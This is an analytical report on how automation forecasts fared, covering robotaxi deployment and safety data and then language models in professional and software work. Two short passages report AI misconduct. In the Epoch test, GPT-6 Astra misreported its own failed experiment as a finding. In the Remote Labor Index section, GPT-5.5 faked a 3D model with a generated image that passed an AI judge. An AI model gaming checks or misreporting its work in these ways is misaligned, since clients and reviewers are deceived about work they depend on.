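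When a car's software can't resolve a situation, it can request advice from a person at a remote centre. State filings that Hubbard analysed show 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California between July and September 2026, or about four per 100 rides and 73 an hour. If each stop took three minutes of staff time, four people could handle the average load, although busy periods would need more. The filings may leave out help given while a car was moving, but they suggest that Karpathy was wrong if he suspected that remote staff did much of the driving.

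Waymo opens service in a new city in stages. It first maps the city and tests its cars there with specialist drivers at the wheel, as it announced in August 2026 that it would do in a German city, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). It then removes the driver but carries only its employees, next invites people from a waiting list, and finally admits everyone. In Houston and Dallas, Waymo took about six months to go from inviting people on the waiting list to admitting everyone. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it announced rides for employees in July 2026 and began admitting the public about eight weeks later. Launches have become much faster since Phoenix, as one would expect from Patel's comparison between applying a general AI model to new work and taking a car to a new city.

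### The service in late 2026

Those three launches brought Waymo to 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), or 13 metropolitan areas according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The counts probably differ because of definitions, since Herger's own list has 14 entries. Herger reports that Waymo has at least 3,800 cars and a service area of about 1,600 square miles. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports a further expansion in October. Even with this expansion, the service area covers only about 0.05 percent of the country's land, though a much larger share of its people live there.

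Waymo aims to give a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. It had reached 500,000 in March, according to American Bazaar (2026). In September it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, which has about 57 percent of its cars, according to Herger's list. If its cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo was giving about 630,000 rides a week in total. To meet its goal, weekly rides would have to grow by nearly 60 percent in three months, after growing by about a quarter in the previous six.

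Herger's own estimate of 4 million rides a month looks much too high. It assumes 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the state filings show only about 1.3 million a month in all of California in July and August.

Extrapolation has misled people here too. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every five months on average. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that they could pass a million by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate, but the next doubling, to 500,000, took 11 months.

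In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9 percent of their miles in California, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Waymo was paying for nearly two miles of driving for every mile it could charge for. A 2018 estimate by the state's air regulator put the share for human ride-hailing drivers at about 39 percent. Hubbard suggests that Waymo's share rose because the company added cars faster than it gained riders, sent some cars to prepare new areas and used its fleet less efficiently while it was returning to freeways. If he is right, the share should fall again.

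Tesla took a different approach, relying on cameras without lidar. According to Sacra, it collected data from about 7 million customers' cars, whose drivers supervise the software, to build a system that can drive anywhere. It started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with human supervisors in the cars, and began running cars without them in 2026. By late October its Houston service area was about 250 square miles, according to Lambert, roughly five times the area Herger lists for Waymo there.

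A company can cover a large area with a handful of cars, so the size of its service area doesn't show how many rides it gives. Tesla also runs its unsupervised taxis only in certain cities, so in practice it has adopted the city-by-city approach it once hoped to avoid. It could still overtake Waymo if its software needs less preparation for each new place, but a few months of unsupervised driving are too little to show how its cars handle rare events.

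### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These are its results for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Result of the crash | Waymo cars per million miles | Human-driven cars per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent |
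| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require, and the human figures from police records for the same counties. The company's researchers left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. They counted every crash, regardless of who was at fault. They publish the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

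One adjustment clearly favours Waymo. People don't report every injury crash to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 percent go unreported. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. The other two comparisons use no such adjustment.

The 95 percent figure is the least precise, because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison of deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for one.

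The percentage reduction also depends heavily on the city. Waymo's injury crashes were 90 percent less common than human drivers' in San Francisco but only 65 percent less common in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate differed much less between the cities, at 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, than the human rate, which was 6.71 and 2.49. A company's percentage advantage should therefore shrink as it expands into places where people drive more safely, even if its cars drive just as well.

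The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, and critics can fairly object to that. Even if sober, attentive people had only half as many serious crashes as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be about 90 percent lower than theirs. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 percent fewer insurance claims for injuries than for all human-driven cars and 90 percent fewer than for recent models. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, led that study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

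Waymo's successive reports allow a rough comparison of its newest software with older versions. Its report up to March 2026 covered 220.6 million miles, with 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. The difference between that report and the one up to June implies about 27 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles from April to June, or roughly 0.5 per million. The newer software at least doesn't seem to be worse.

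Waymo's cars avoid some types of crash much better than others. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while Waymo's cars had 15. For front-to-rear crashes the numbers were 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48 percent. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, but it could also cause such crashes by braking unexpectedly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types rather than their rates, so it needs no mileage data. Its results also suggest that driverless cars have unusually few junction crashes.

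### Failures in unusual situations

The crash comparison leaves out freeways and dangerous mistakes that don't hurt anyone, and Waymo has had serious trouble with both. It has responded to several problems with recalls, in which a company reports a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and then usually corrects the software. American Bazaar counted six Waymo recalls by June 2026, for faults that included hitting gates and chains, driving illegally around school buses, and driving into flooded roads.

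The sixth recall concerned freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo's cars had driven past signs for closed ramps. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that a car either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. In the second case, a rule that normally makes the car safer sent it into danger, much as Cruise's rule about pulling over did.

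Waymo took its cars off freeways in May, around the time floods stopped its service in Atlanta (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). It returned to freeways at the end of July. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from the state's freeways. The department said three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

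Waymo's cars have also kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to end the behaviour. Waymo finished installing the update in November 2025, but a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the reported incidents came afterwards (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The update may still have helped. Waymo's fleet has probably driven further since then than in all the years before, so the rate per mile may have fallen even though the number of incidents rose. But passing a stopped school bus even occasionally endangers children.

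A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a different weakness, the cars' reliance on remote staff. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. When lights failed across the city, many cars sent requests at once, some blocked the road while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service. A small remote team is enough when cars get into difficulty separately, as they usually do, but an event that affects the whole fleet can overwhelm the team in minutes.

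Waymo's cars can fail in these ways and still have a good crash record. They are never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, as human drivers sometimes are, but they have trouble with situations that most people would find merely odd. Even a new human driver can generally understand a police officer's wave without being trained on it. The trade-off has so far been good for passengers, but regulators may still restrict the cars because of mistakes that no careful person would make, as California has now done on freeways.

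### Effects on drivers' earnings

Most ride-hailing drivers are independent contractors, so nobody has to lay them off. If driverless taxis take their work, the first signs should be longer waits between rides and lower earnings.

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have had lower pay and fewer fares since Waymo arrived in June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). The union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each driverless ride, partly to retrain drivers. In Los Angeles, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

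Wider data show a smaller effect. Quartz reports figures from Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings, for five metropolitan areas with driverless taxis. Drivers there completed 5.3 percent fewer trips per hour in late 2025 than a year earlier, compared with a 2.6 percent fall nationwide. Driverless taxis can account for at most about half of the decline, unless they also affected the national figure. For someone who used to do 80 trips in a 40-hour week, the extra loss is about two trips a week.

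Uber and Lyft may have absorbed some of the damage. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* finds that over two years the companies' fee rate fell by 17.6 percent in the five areas, while it rose by 6.9 percent nationwide. Bonuses per trip nearly tripled in those areas and rose by 41 percent nationwide. Waymo may have forced the companies to offer better terms, but Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate Waymo's effect from other local changes.

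Driverless taxis have a larger share of the market than the fall in drivers' trips suggests. The research company YipitData estimated their share of the value of bookings at 15 percent in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to the Russian article *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* ("Waymo has taken up to 19 percent of the taxi market in big US cities"; Darth Sahara, 2026). If the total number of rides had stayed the same, drivers would have lost about that share of their work.

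One reason they didn't may be that some Waymo rides add to Uber trips instead of replacing them. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares Uber customers who took up Waymo with customers in the same cities who never used it. Both groups cut their Uber trips at nearly the same rate, while the Waymo users' total trips rose by 11 percent. Only 268 people in the sample had taken up Waymo, and they were unusually heavy users, so other riders may behave differently. The number of drivers may also have fallen, leaving more trips for those who remained.

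Some passengers need a driver for more than driving, such as help with a wheelchair, and a driverless car has no one to provide it. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) quotes Leah Kaplan, who studied the subject at George Washington University, as saying it is easy to forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing". But most passengers with no luggage need only the ride, so ride-hailing drivers' other tasks protect their jobs much less than radiologists' other tasks protect theirs.

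### How late the forecasts were

The delay depended largely on whether the forecaster had limited where the cars would drive:

| Forecast | Years allowed | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2017: Level 4 cars in restricted areas | 5 | 3 |
| Brin, 2012: cars commercially available, if a local taxi service counts | 10 | 8 |
| Brin, 2012: the public can experience them | 5 | 8 |
| Musk, 2013: Tesla will be making self-driving cars | 3 | At least 12 |
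| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy | 2 | 11 so far |
| Zimmer, 2016: driverless cars give most Lyft rides | 5 | 10 so far |

A small service in one city was enough to fulfill the first three forecasts. The last three required cars that could go nearly anywhere, or a fleet large enough to replace most of a company's drivers, and these forecasts have overrun their timelines by a factor of two to five or more. McKinsey and Musk expected much the same technology, but McKinsey's forecast required it to do far less.

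Driverless cars have barely begun to replace drivers in general. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to Waymo. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars were covering about 200 million miles a year in its five main areas, or about one mile for every 16,000 that Americans drove in 2022.

Sceptics' forecasts also have a mixed record. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane cited a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be extremely hard to replicate in software. Three years later, driverless cars were making such turns at DARPA's contest. Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in 2016 that cars able to drive in every situation, known as Level 5, would not arrive until 2075. His forecast has held so far, since no company yet has such a car. However, the public could ride in driverless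 taxis by 2020, much sooner than some readers might have inferred from his forecast.

Urmson's 2019 estimate that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to spread, which means until some time between 2049 and 2069, still looks reasonable. To cover half of all American driving, Waymo and its competitors would have to drive about 8,000 times Waymo's current mileage, or double it 13 times. Waymo's mileage in California nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, driverless cars would cover half of American driving by about 2039, ten years before Urmson's range begins. But Waymo drove many of the extra miles without passengers, and its rides grew by only 53 percent. At 53 percent a year, driverless cars would reach half in about 2047, and growth usually slows as a service gets larger.

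## Language models in office and software work

Software that reads scans and cars that drive themselves each do one kind of work. A language model can draft a contract, analyse a spreadsheet and write a program, so forecasts about language models usually cover many occupations at once. By 2026 these models were writing most of the new code at the companies that build them. But when the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

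### Isolated tasks and finished projects

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on work that people do for a living. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the model's output with a person's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

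The best model in the original GDPval paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI gave no result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

By this measure, a language model was already doing better than experienced professionals in the spring of 2026. But a GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, so the model doesn't have to find out what the client wants. The comparison also shows only which file is better, so if both are poor, the model can win with work no client would accept.

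The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, and describe it in *Remote Labor Index*. According to Xinzhiyuan, its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. People compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

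In October 2025 the best agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 results of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, the successor to the model that scored 83 percent on GDPval.

Much of that gap exists because many of the index's projects require 3D models, video or sound, and agents are still weak at operating the software that produces them. Law firms have little need for such work, so the index probably understates what a model could do there. GDPval probably overstates it because its instructions are tidy.

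The increase from 2.5 to 15.8 percent also reflects a better set-up. In the newer tests, a second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, and the other models up to $50. If Fable 5 used its whole budget every time, each accepted project would cost about $950, because it would have to attempt more than six projects to get one accepted. The freelancers' projects were worth about $600 on average. A client who knew in advance which projects Fable 5 could do would pay no more than $150 for each, so much of the saving depends on predicting the model's failures.

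Fable 5's first published score, 16.1 percent, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Xinzhiyuan reports that the model would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed all 22 missing projects. The later score of 15.8 percent corresponds to completing 38 of the 240.

Scores on other tests of professional work also vary widely:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
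|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Match or beat a professional's file | 83 percent (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Complete multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting | 75.5 percent (Sonnet 5.5, September 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Meet the requirements Epoch sets for its own staff | 65 percent (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Deliver a project that a client would accept | 15.8 percent (Fable 5, July 2026) |
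| GDPx | Complete difficult tasks in fields such as chip design and finance | 12 percent (best model, November 2026) |

The APEX-Agents score comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The GDPx score comes from *GDPx* by Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), who deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate. They argue that AI's impact will be concentrated in a few valuable fields, and in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* they criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. Each of the five percentages depends mostly on which tasks the designers chose and how strictly they marked the results, and none is an estimate of the share of jobs that AI could do.

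Epoch's test most closely resembles an employer's decision, because the people who assigned the work also depended on the results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens (pieces of text) to finish, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

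The result slightly understates how much of the work models can do, because Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will always fail at the tasks that remain, even while they take over more of the work.

### METR's trials of programmers

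Benchmarks don't measure how well people work with AI tools. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks from open-source projects, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

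Earlier experiments had found the opposite. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks (margin of error about 20 points either way), and less experienced developers gained more. Both results can be right, because METR's programmers were experts on their own projects and had little to gain from an assistant's knowledge.

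METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR thought the real time savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason.

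When programmers withhold tasks from a trial, the trial can miss a large effect. If AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25 percent overall when the tasks are equally long. A programmer who submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up will appear to save nothing. METR could no longer get a fair comparison, so it decided to change the design. The 19 percent slowdown is therefore a poor guide to programming in late 2026, though it is a good measurement of how early 2025 tools affected expert programmers.

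### A company that doubled its output

Most programmers don't take part in trials, but they leave detailed records of their work. To change a program, they submit a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews before they are merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

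They succeeded in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output hardly changed right after the order. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they began using AI, and kept rising as they used it more.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The doubling is much better established than AI's share of it. The main estimate from He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is a rise of 46 percent from AI. Two stricter methods give 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers reasonably think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

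The extra code shifted the pressure to reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also wrote comments on a smaller share, about 39 percent in early 2025 and 21 percent by April 2026. Because there were also more pull requests, the number that went through without a written human comment roughly quadrupled.

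This did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with repairs. But these measures reflect only faults that somebody has noticed. They wouldn't yet show an undiscovered security hole, or code that nobody will understand in three years.

Other companies and open-source projects seem to have the same trouble. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. On the code-sharing site GitHub, most AI-generated pull requests get no review at all, according to Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*

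The doubling in pull requests per developer didn't make the company's developers redundant. If pull requests rose 3.1-fold in total and about 2.1-fold per active developer, about 50% more people were submitting code by the end. Some of the additional people may have been managers who hadn't written much code before, since managers had the largest proportional gain of any group.

### From code to released software

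A merged pull request is still not a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools. The earliest completed a line as the developer typed. Later agents worked beside the developer, and the latest carry out a whole task alone. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and measured the change at each stage of production:

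| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by only 30 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair, because agents that work alone can't publish a release. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers therefore didn't estimate these agents' effect on releases. Excluding these agents, commits still rose by 140 percent.

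Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes, testing and preparing a launch. They estimate how easily AI output can substitute for human effort at each stage, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A value of 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work in proportion, and a high value would mean that code can stand in for that work. In a simplified version of their model with one stage, where code (*C*) and human effort (*H*) both start at 1 and count equally, output is

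(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. After the first doubling, the company gains much more from speeding up its reviewers than from producing more code.

The number of releases may understate the gain. A team that publishes monthly will have 12 releases a year however much it puts in each. The study also doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use. But the researchers found a similar loss among consumers. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces they examined, yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps weren't very good, or people hadn't found them yet.

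Human attention is also scarce at Anthropic, which has reorganised its work around AI more thoroughly than most companies. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff outside the technical teams would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead.

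### When AI came to write 90 percent of code

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. That October, just after the deadline, he told Salesforce head Marc Benioff that Anthropic had reached 90 percent, then narrowed the claim to some of its teams. Much of the coverage left out that qualification, according to The State of AI. Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code* reports that the company-wide figure published in 2026 was more than 80 percent of merged code.

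The best-documented case of AI writing 90 percent of code is the company that He and colleagues studied. AI wrote almost none of its pull requests before the 2025 order and about 90 percent by April 2026. The company itself labeled which pull requests were AI-written, and pull requests vary in length. But the median AI-written pull request had 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others, so AI's share of the lines was probably at least as high.

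Amodei's forecast therefore came true on time, or within weeks, for some teams at Anthropic, and about seven months late at an ordinary software company with an unlimited budget for AI tools. It was false for the world's code as a whole at the deadline, and nobody has since measured AI's share of that code. It still did better than any of the insiders' other ambitious short-range forecasts, including Musk's for driverless cars, which were wrong by many years. Anyone who dismissed Amodei's forecast in March 2025 would have been badly wrong about software companies by the following spring.

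The forecast was about who writes code, but a high AI share doesn't show that people write less of it. If a team kept writing 10,000 lines a month by hand while its agents added 90,000, AI would be writing 90 percent of the code. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did two years earlier. If AI writes 80 percent of that, the remaining 20 percent is still 1.6 times what an engineer shipped before. People there probably type much less than they used to, but the published share isn't enough to show that.

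### Why software moved faster

Programmers can often check a program automatically, using tests that run the code and compare the results with the right answers. An agent can use these tests to find its own mistakes and try again within minutes. If an agent succeeds on half of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it will produce at least one correct program in five attempts 97 percent of the time, and a perfect test will identify it.

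Real tests miss some errors, and retrying can't make up for that. If the test passes one wrong program in ten, it will accept on average 50 right programs and 5 wrong ones in every 100 attempts by the same agent. About 9 percent of accepted programs will be wrong, however many times the agent retries.

For most office work, the available checks are much worse. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models. It then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. People had therefore rejected at least 65 percent of the projects that the judge accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it was supposed to have modelled in 3D. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file and looking at the model, and agents are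 still poor at using 3D software. Better judges may follow as agents improve at operating software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, up from 65.7 percent for the previous model.

Developers can also usually undo a bad change to code before any customer sees it, whereas a car crash can't be undone. A programmer can therefore give an agent a task it will probably fail, and lose only a few dollars and the time it takes to check the result. The company in He and colleagues' study spent about $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

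The law rarely restricts who can write software either. Nobody needs a licence to write most software, and no insurer requires a qualified person to sign the code before it will pay. There are exceptions, such as the programs that control aircraft and medical devices. Otherwise, a company can change who writes its code as soon as its managers agree.

Finally, the people who build coding agents use them all day, so a programmer at OpenAI or Anthropic who finds a fault can report it to a colleague the same morning. Google's researchers, by contrast, learned about the poor lighting in Thai clinics only by putting their eye-screening system there. OpenAI says its coding agents put in 3.1 workdays for each human workday (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*).

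Even within software, the gains are smaller where these advantages are weaker. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects begun since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Old programs tend to have fewer tests and more unwritten rules, but the newer projects at this company also used different programming languages, which could explain some of the difference. The programmers in METR's study also worked on old projects.

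### Adoption and jobs

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). In programming, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. But people still use AI for far fewer tasks than it could help with. In computing and mathematical jobs, a language model could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but people were using Claude for only about a third of all tasks, according to a 2026 analysis by Anthropic.

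The gap exists partly because adoption is slow and partly because the remaining tasks are harder. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said in January that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, and that human oversight is more valuable on those tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

The American software industry had 2.37 million workers in May 2026, about 4 percent below its peak of 2.48 million, according to government figures cited in Live in the Future. AI may have contributed to the fall, but software companies had also hired very heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. Those two factors alone could easily have caused a fall of this size.

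Employers increasingly give AI as the reason for layoffs. They blamed it for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, which cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The newsletter coai notes that employers attributed 40 percent of the cuts they announced in May to AI, in a month when the economy added 172,000 jobs. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so 100,000 in half a year is about 1 percent of the total. The count is also unreliable. It may include cuts that had other causes, because a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting staff because of AI, and it misses jobs that disappear when companies stop replacing people who leave.

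If AI is reducing employment, young workers are the most likely to be affected early, because a company can cancel a vacancy more easily than it can dismiss someone. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. In 2026, Anthropic reported no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers since late 2022. But it found that people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14 percent lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant.

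Wilmers and colleagues report that junior posts also make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical vacancies than before, and that its managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical knowledge. But a fast-growing company can hire more juniors even as their share falls. If it hired 30 juniors among 100 people one year and 60 among 300 the next, their share would fall from 30 to 20 percent while their number doubled. It is also unclear why companies would drop juniors in particular. In a study by He and colleagues, AI raised the output of both junior and senior developers, and the researchers found no clear difference between the two increases.

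Total employment will be slow to show whether the forecasts were right. In an occupation where new graduates make up 4 percent of the staff each year, a 14 percent fall in their hiring reduces total employment by about 0.6 percent after one year and less than 3 percent after five. An ordinary change in the economy could hide a decline that small, even though one in seven jobs for new graduates has gone. A 14 percent fall is also far less than the half of entry-level office jobs that Amodei said could disappear by 2030.

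## Why insiders discounted reliability and integration

In May 2026 Sam Altman said at a bank's conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He thought OpenAI's predictions had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong'*. Other insiders have also looked back on their forecasts, and researchers have scored large groups of experts' forecasts on questions that now have answers. Neither the insiders' accounts nor the scores identify a single mistake that explains why forecasts were wrong.

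### What insiders said afterwards

Altman changed his mind partly because of his experience letting AI answer Slack messages and email. He had underestimated the "human part" of employment, according to *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (Small, 2026). Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More* reports his claim that the companies using AI most aggressively are often hiring. AI may not be the reason, because fast-growing companies tend to both buy new tools and hire people. His retraction may also be premature, since it covers only what had happened by May 2026, and young people were already starting fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI.

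In a 2025 email to the New York Times, Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly, had not made clear that he meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). Speaking too broadly explains his advice to stop training radiologists but not the missed date, because his five-year forecast was already about image analysis and failed for most kinds of scan. The direction of his prediction had also changed a little. By then he expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images within a few years, which keeps radiologists in the job.

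When people in the car industry retracted their forecasts, they mostly gave new dates. Ford's Jim Hackett conceded in 2019 that the industry had overestimated how soon the cars would arrive, and Urmson changed his estimate from four and a half years to 30 to 50. Musk has said more about how he went wrong. In July 2021 he wrote on Twitter that he hadn't expected self-driving to be so hard, but that the difficulty was obvious in retrospect. Two years later he told investors that each new version of Tesla's software improved quickly and then levelled off, and that he had extrapolated from the period of fast improvement. He called himself "the boy who cried FSD" (Full Self-Driving, the software's name). He then predicted that the software would be better than a human driver by the end of that year, but it was not.

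Financial incentives encouraged some of the early dates predicted for driverless cars. As The Ringer observed, companies in 2019 could make more money from the idea of driverless cars than from the cars themselves.

### Tasks and jobs

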